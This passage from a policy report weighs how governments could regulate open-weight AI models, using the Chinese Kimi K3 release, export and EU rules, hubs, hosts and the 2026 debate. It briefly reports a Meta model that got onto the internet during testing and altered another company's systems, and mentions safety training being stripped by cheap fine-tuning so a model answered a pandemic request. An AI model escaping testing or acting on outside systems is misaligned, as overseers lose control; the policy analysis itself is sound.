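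China also has reasons to keep allowing open releases. Among those Webster lists, they bring attention to Chinese startups, may bring business to Chinese cloud companies, and put pressure on expensive American rivals. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* records that Chinese policy documents since 2023 have promised to help developing countries build up their AI. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because the government already watches what its citizens do online, but he thinks hacking threats to Chinese interests might. If so, Beijing would act when a model endangered China, which may be later than other countries would like.

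### American rules on developers

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a rule on advanced chips and AI models. It required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all published weights, and also closed models weaker than the best published one, since foreigners could already download something better. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. But requiring a licence to export a file has no effect once anyone can download it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

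AKE's *China* (2026), a note from a risk consultancy, reports that Moonshot's release of K3 reopened a debate in Washington over whether the government should restrict open models the way it restricts chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions. The administration could also put Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before sending it goods, software or technology.

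Being on the Entity List has not stopped the Chinese developer Zhipu from publishing models. The Commerce Department listed it in January 2025, and 17 months later it released GLM-5.2. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but Americans can still download the models it publishes.

Treasury sanctions are harsher, because they forbid Americans from doing any business with the target. If Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, an American host of K3 large enough to need Moonshot's agreement could not sign one without breaking the sanctions, and would break the licence if it carried on without signing. Companies using the model internally need no agreement and would be harder to reach. The law behind most sanctions bars the president from blocking imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped restrictions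 on TikTok, and Moonshot could try the same argument about free weights.

Congress has three major proposals before it, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They would affect open weights in different ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so an open developer would mainly face evaluations and the risk of a block.
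- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. For a closed model this is one of several chances to act, since the regulator can still order changes afterwards. For an open one it is the only chance.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do unprompted to third parties. An open developer would be answering for behaviour on machines it cannot see. The liability would not extend to a criminal who deliberately used the model for a break-in.

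Laws like these bind companies with staff and property in the United States, such as Meta, Amazon and Reflection. Moonshot could ignore them unless the regulator also had power over the American firms that host its models.

### European rules on developers

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, these developers have had to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

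The EU AI Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes the weights under a free licence does not have to write the technical documentation, and one based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. Both must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

K3 probably falls outside the exemption even if its training stayed under the threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as free if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and K3's licence requires one from large hosting companies. The Commission can also class a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, regardless of how much computation its training used. The duties would then apply to Moonshot in full, but some fit a published model poorly. Securing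 the weights is pointless once they are public, and a developer can reduce most risks only before publication.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the market. Models published before August 2025 have another year to comply, but K3 came out later, so it does not. Large fines are unlikely soon. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission first fined one of the largest platforms more than two years after the rules began to apply to them.

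A developer can also exclude the EU, as Meta did in 2025 when its licence for the Llama 4 models withheld the right to use them from people and companies based there. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. People who modify a model take on duties only if their further training uses more than a third of the original training computation. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so these duties apply to almost no modified versions.

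Most of the companies that the EU would have to regulate are foreign. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes a choice between closed American models and open Chinese ones, and warns that relying on the Chinese models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Mistral is the only leading open-weight developer headquartered in the EU. European regulators will therefore depend mainly on foreign companies wanting to sell in Europe, and on orders to the European firms that use their models.

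### Model hubs

The two most important hubs for open-weight models are Hugging Face in the United States and Alibaba's ModelScope in China. American law shields websites from most liability for what their users post, with exceptions for copyright and federal crimes, so Hugging Face has few legal duties to look for dangerous models. It still removes some, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board.

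Removing a model from a hosting site works poorly once the model is popular. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users soon put the model back on the same site. In May 2025 pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models that imitate real people. By July users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. The payment processors could force Civitai to ban the models, but they had no influence over users who had already saved the files.

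A government can still order a hub to take down models that have no good use, such as image generators tuned to produce child sexual abuse material. Removal makes them harder for casual users to find. An order to delete K3 would be harder to enforce, because Hugging Face would have to find every renamed and rounded copy among more than three million models, and ModelScope would not obey a foreign government.

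### Hosts and the companies that use models

Large cloud companies, most of them American, run open models for customers, as do dozens of smaller firms. A host sees its customers' requests, so a government can give it the same orders it could give the maker of a closed model. The host has the same incentive to obey, because it too has premises, staff and bank accounts. Hosts abroad, including Moonshot itself, escape these orders. A customer can also escape them by renting bare machines from a cloud company and loading the weights privately, since the cloud company does not normally monitor what its machines are doing.

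Some supporters of restrictions claim that a government need not stop downloads, because it could forbid companies to host or use a model and let hobbyists keep their files. The United States took a similar approach in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the country. Kaspersky's American business closed within months, but people who already had the program could legally keep using it. The department can also prohibit transactions in communications technology from China.

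How well a ban on corporate use would work depends on its aim. If the worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, or that hidden flaws in a model will end up in important software, a ban that most companies obey achieves most of its purpose. Companies have reason to obey, since they have auditors, lawyers and employees who might report them. If the worry is hacking or pathogens, the ban misses the people who matter, because criminal groups will ignore it. A rule on hosts would do more, since it takes away the cheapest way to run a large model without buying a server.

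Enforcement would not be simple even against law-abiding firms. Customers of Cursor, an American coding tool, were using a Chinese model without knowing it until a user spotted its name in the software's messages. Cursor's maker then acknowledged, in March 2026, that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Restrictions would disrupt many users. By Lawfare's account, Chinese open models had grown to about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024. Defenders would also lose tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate July's break-in. The industry is lobbying against restrictions. In August Microsoft (2026) published an open letter calling open-weight models an important part of a strong American AI ecosystem. In Nvidia's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the companies concede that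 released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but stress that open weights keep customers from being locked in to a single provider. Nvidia sells chips for running models and Microsoft rents out machines to run them on, so neither is neutral, though the point about lock-in is sound.

### Individuals

Nobody knows how many people keep open-weight models on their own machines, but the number is certainly in the millions. A government can prosecute them for fraud or intrusion like anyone else. It could also ban possession of particular models. In 2025 the British government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing AI models made to generate sexual images of children. Police could enforce such a ban without searching every computer, by adding the charge when they find such a model on a machine seized for other reasons. The ban would also harm no legitimate user. A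 ban on possessing K3 would be about as hard to enforce as the British one, and it would make criminals of programmers and researchers.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts may limit some of these rules. No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. That would guard against a repeat of the encryption cases, in which a court struck down export rules partly because officials could refuse a licence without any review.

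The encryption rulings on source code don't easily apply to model weights, since nobody reads weights the way programmers read code. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and publishing a scientific result is a classic form of speech. Even if courts treated weights as speech, a government could defend a rule on them by arguing that it targets what the weights do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

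The protections Vagle has in mind would matter most if developers needed approval before releasing a model. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing office to decide quickly and, if it wanted to refuse a license, to go to court itself and get a prompt ruling. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, and a judge would need to understand the results. A regulator could meet these requirements more easily if it examined only the few strongest models and started before the developer had finished training.

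Rules on other points in the chain are safer from First Amendment challenges. Selling chips and running a model for paying customers are commercial activities, which the government has more freedom to regulate. A Chinese company publishing from Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but if weights count as speech, Americans have a right to receive them from abroad.

### What each point could have done about Kimi K3

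| Point | Who and where | What a government could have done about K3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | A handful, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China | Delayed its training. The United States tried, and says Moonshot used restricted chips anyway. | Slows developers but is unlikely to stop one model |
| The developer | Moonshot, in Beijing | China could have refused to let it publish. Under the October draft K3 would have needed a licence, and would have got one automatically. | Strong until release, for one government only |
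| Model hubs | Two main ones, in the United States and China | An American order could have removed K3 from Hugging Face but not from ModelScope. | Weak after the first days |
| Hosts | Seven on OpenRouter on the first day, and more since | The United States could have made American hosts drop K3, or screen requests to it. | Strong against casual misuse, weak against determined misuse |
| Companies that use models | Very many, everywhere | A ban would have kept most large American firms off K3. | Useful against dependence, not against crime |
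| Individuals | Unknown, everywhere | Police could have prosecuted harm after it happened. | Works only through ordinary criminal law |

Enforcement would have been most effective against the developer before 27 July, and only China's government could have done this. Washington and Brussels could either act on chips years earlier or on their own hosts and companies afterwards. Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, and for Chinese models those chokepoints are mostly in China.

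K3.1 Pro went through that one strong point in the autumn. It is the same size as K3, so it exceeds the draft's limit, and its weights were released after the duty to register took effect. Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training, but the duty did not require this, because Announcement No. 48 covers who will receive a technology and for what purpose, not whether the model is safe.

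## The argument that open-weight models cannot be regulated, premise by premise

Only China's government could have kept Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, and no government can now take the weights back. Cases like this lead many people to conclude that rules on open weights are pointless. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
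2. Safeguards on published weights do not hold, because users can remove them.
3. If one country forbids release, developers elsewhere will publish instead.
4. Serious harm needs only a few users, so a rule that stops most people still fails.

Therefore rules on open weights cannot prevent the harm, and governments should prepare for it instead.

The premises support one another. If nobody can recall weights or protect them, a rule has to act before release. If other developers will publish anyway, one country's pre-release rule achieves nothing. And if a few users are enough to cause serious harm, a government cannot settle for partial success.

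The public version of the argument is usually shorter. The technology reporter Tony Peng said that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would "only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. MacCarthy (2026) quotes and disputes him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

### Recall and safeguards

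Both sides accept that a developer cannot recall published weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls release irreversible, and NVIDIA and other companies in effect said the same in a July 2026 letter opposing restrictions. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disputes only how much this matters. He argues that bad actors would still need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company, and that an American ban could reach both. He compares this to gun bans, which he says have made the public safer even though they leave some outlaws armed.

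The comparison with guns is weak, because a smuggled gun arms one person and a copied file can supply everyone. MacCarthy's other comparison, with child abuse images, is closer, because people can copy those freely too and the law against them is still worth having. But nobody has a legitimate use for the images, while thousands of companies have legitimate uses for K3. A ban would make those companies stop using the model, and a determined criminal could still look for it on ModelScope or a file-sharing site.

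MacCarthy gives an example of how little protection safeguards provide. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI used a Chinese open-weight model that someone had modified so it no longer refused requests. He told it that he wanted to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct.

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models have the same weakness. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect the examples, close the account or change the service, while Zhipu has no such control over someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2.

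Removable safeguards can still be worth having. In the mathematical model of release decisions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), skilled attackers always remove the safeguards, but the safeguards are still worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct. The premise also does not apply to filtering training data, which does not rely on refusals that a user could remove.

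With those exceptions, both premises are true, but they also support regulating models before release, because there is more reason to check a model if its developer cannot correct mistakes afterward. The case against regulation therefore depends mostly on the claims about other countries and small numbers of users.

### Displacement

Displacement happens when a government restricts an activity and it moves to another country, supplier or hidden channel. In a 2026 paper, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions would have this effect. He expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push people towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI.

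Gomes offers two main pieces of evidence. In December 2025, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips using falsified shipping papers. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

These cases show that people evade rules on chips and chatbots, but they don't test a ban on releasing model weights. An employee barred from one chatbot can open another website, while a developer who wants to replace a banned open-weight model has to build one. The better test is to ask who would still publish open-weight models if particular governments banned their release.

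The premise is correct for a ban by the United States alone. Meta, Amazon and Reflection would stop publishing open models, and users would turn to Chinese ones, which are mostly stronger. A Chinese ban would have more effect, because most of the leading open developers are Chinese. By Raschka's count, when Amazon released Ergo, the best American open model, it was about three months further behind closed models than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was. Without the Chinese models, the open frontier would have been about three months further back. The real effect would probably be larger, because American developers also learn from Chinese releases.

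If the United States and China both forbade release, Mistral and a few developers in other countries would remain. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. The remaining tenth is more than enough for a training run the size of K3's, but few teams outside the two countries have the skill to do one well. A joint ban would probably delay a dangerous open model for longer than a ban by either country alone, though falling training costs would shorten the delay each year.

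So displacement is close to certain if the United States acts alone, but would be much weaker if China joined in. China's draft export rules would give it the means to do so, since officials could end the automatic granting of licences. It is less clear that China wants to, because open releases serve its interests abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would be a victim too. MacCarthy points out that American and Chinese police already cooperate against child abuse networks and scam centres. He would also make compliance with safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. That would put some pressure on Moonshot, which earns money from hosting, but less on a developer that only gives its weights away.

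Gomes prefers to regulate hardware. Future AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and check in with a licensing authority, and would lose some functions if they failed to do so. He accepts that existing chips would stay outside the system for years. The scheme would also do little about a small model on a laptop.

His stronger point is that restrictions would hurt poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, open weights are one of the few ways to run a good model without sending data to a foreign company. A rule that covered every open model would remove that option, which is a good reason to restrict only the most dangerous ones.

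### Harms that need only a few users

The last premise is false for most misuse, such as fraud, where a rule that stops most offenders is worth having. It is true for pathogens, and perhaps for attacks on power grids, where nearly everyone must comply for a rule to work.

Even for pathogens, the advice to prepare "instead" does not follow. Take again the 10,000 people who would each have a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic. Suppose that a rule stops 99 percent of them. Suppose also that DNA screening, vaccines and protective equipment could cut each person's chance from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The chance of at least one epidemic is then:

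| | No preparation | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Almost 100% | 63% |
| Rule that stops 99% | 63% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, and no rule on open weights is likely to stop 99 percent of misusers, but the pattern does not depend on them. A rule reduces the number of people who try, preparation reduces each person's chance of success, and the risk depends on the product of the two. A rule that looks useless by itself may be valuable once other defences have made each attempt unlikely to succeed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on the development and spread of AI.

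### The first dangerous model and the tenth

The effect of a rule on one release depends on what else is available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that governments should judge open models by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and other tools already pose.

Commey's model gives this a simple form. Suppose a group would otherwise get an equivalent model at a steady average rate of λ times a year. After *t* years, the release has added:

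usefulness of the model × e^(−λ*t*)

The second factor is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Suppose a developer publishes the first open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a well-funded terrorist group would have needed two years on average to get the same help elsewhere (λ = 0.5 per year). A year later, there is a 61 percent chance that the group would still have lacked that help without the model, so publishing it made a large difference. An unskilled person acting alone might never have found a substitute, and so gains nearly all of the model's usefulness.

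If nine such models are already available, anyone who wants the ability can download one of them, so blocking a tenth protects almost nobody and deprives defenders of a tool. The tenth model still adds risk if it is much easier to use, for instance because it runs on a laptop when the earlier ones needed a server.

A closed model with the same ability is only a partial substitute for an open one, because its maker can refuse requests and report customers. A regulator who treated the two as equal would wrongly approve the first open release with that ability because it was already on sale in a closed model.

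Marginal risk is also a weak test when developers release models in small steps. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below a rival open model on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, so it added no risk by that comparison, but it added a great deal compared with K3. If each developer only has to stay close to the best model already released, ten releases that are each 5 percent more dangerous than the last will together raise the danger by 63 percent, though no single release will have looked dangerous enough to stop. A regulator can avoid this by also setting a fixed capability limit in advance, such as the ability to guide a novice through a particular task.

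### What a delay buys

Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, made the best-known case for adaptation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that AI models could soon help people commit attacks that kill thousands or millions, but rejects the idea that governments can indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

Her reason is that reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Regulators can enforce a rule on frontier models by tracking the few largest training runs, but a rule against models that help novices make smallpox has to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, and each year more people can build one. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

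She calls the time between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open model matching it an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what is coming and can screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, fund vaccines and help power companies secure their networks. She supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer, but disagrees with people who want to prevent them permanently.

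Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are more sceptical of restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would be dangerous. If many products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. And if a model leaked, a society that had relied on restriction would have no other defence. In a 2026 sequel from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that restriction can provide a delay of "at most a few months".

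Their main evidence is historical. For years, free programs have found software flaws far faster than people can. Attackers could use them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools part of routine testing. They concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Their case is weaker in biology. They say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. But a model that can work out why an experiment failed helps its user more than a web page does.

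Commey's model shows when a few months help. Suppose chosen defenders get a model first and the public gets it after a delay of τ years. Defenders finish their protection at an average rate of μ a year, and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ. The chance that a defender is ready before attackers have the ability by either route is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies this to three defenders with illustrative speeds. Attackers take an average of a year to find a substitute in the first two results columns and a month in the last.

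| Defender and average time to prepare | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 6-month delay, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, 1 month | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Hospital network, 1 year | 32% | 43% | 8% |
| Vaccine programme, 5 years | 8% | 12% | 2% |

A six-month delay is enough for a software company that repairs flaws quickly, and a longer one would not help it. The hospital benefits from every extra month. The vaccine programme would need a delay of years, which no country can enforce alone. Amodei likewise argues that in biology, attackers may be able to act quickly with widely available materials, while defence takes years even in the best case.

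A delay achieves nothing if attackers already have an equivalent model or if nobody uses the time. It can do harm if it holds defenders back more than attackers. Commey notes that a state agency or criminal group may steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries, while a small defender has none of these options. Being able to buy a model also does not guarantee that it will help with defence. The closed models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate July's break-in had been on sale for weeks.

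Governments have been slow to use the time they had. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. More than a year later, neither the United States nor the European Union has a DNA screening law that covers every seller. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes AI-discovered software flaws to the organisations that must fix them. The announcement included no figures on how quickly those organisations fix the flaws.

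Commey also compared four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, release with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of cases, early access for defenders in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. But Commey chose the assumptions without data, and permanent control's share ranged from 8 to 32 percent depending on how widely the assumptions varied. The results are therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for recommending a policy.

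### The public debate of July and August 2026

K3's release turned these arguments into a political dispute. American officials were considering measures against Chinese laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the industry's 24 July letter against restrictions. More than 230 companies and organisations signed, including Google and OpenAI, which signed a few days later. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

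The signatories admit that released weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that outsiders can find flaws in weights they can examine, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They also say restrictions would drive innovation overseas. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

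Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. He wants to prevent this with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. To guard against hacking and biological attacks, he wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He also rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and says testing should settle the matter.

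Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The headline of Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning, much like training on other people's writing. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic "an awkward messenger" because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, finds the company's worries about hacking credible but expects restrictions to favour large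 AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Anthropic gains if open models face more obstacles, and Nvidia gains if they spread, so neither side's motives settle much. A better objection is that a single testing standard could keep the strongest models closed without mentioning open weights. A closed model might pass because its maker's filters block dangerous requests, while an open model with the same abilities would fail because anyone can remove its safeguards. That result would be justified if the open model were more dangerous, but it would come close to what the critics fear. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and concedes that testing would work only if China took part.

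MacCarthy also wants equal testing, and objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open models. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during testing and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and he sees no sense in testing that version less strictly for that reason. He goes further than Amodei because he wants the government to outlaw models that fail and to enforce the ban through hubs and cloud companies. His proposal works best on a model that fails before release. If a model fails after release, the ban reaches only people who rely on American companies.

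Tiered release is a middle option between publishing a model and withholding it. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open and let only approved researchers download those above a safety threshold, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Opus 4 as a possible aid to making weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely published a model that scored higher on general tests. One company's caution achieves little if its rivals follow different standards. Weights released only to approved researchers can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved applicants, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Researchers who use a model on the developer's servers cannot leak it this way, but they cannot study it as freely.

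In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, proposes holding developers responsible for testing and release, hubs for the origin and integrity of files, product makers for what an AI system has permission to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who then causes a crash. The scheme suits accidents in commercial products but does less about a criminal who runs a model privately, because that person controls both the permissions and the use.

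Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model made mass-casualty harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. Whether a ban meets the second condition depends on who imposes it. If a Chinese developer were about to publish such a model, or had an equivalent ready, an American ban on releases would not meet the condition, however dangerous the model was, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing could.
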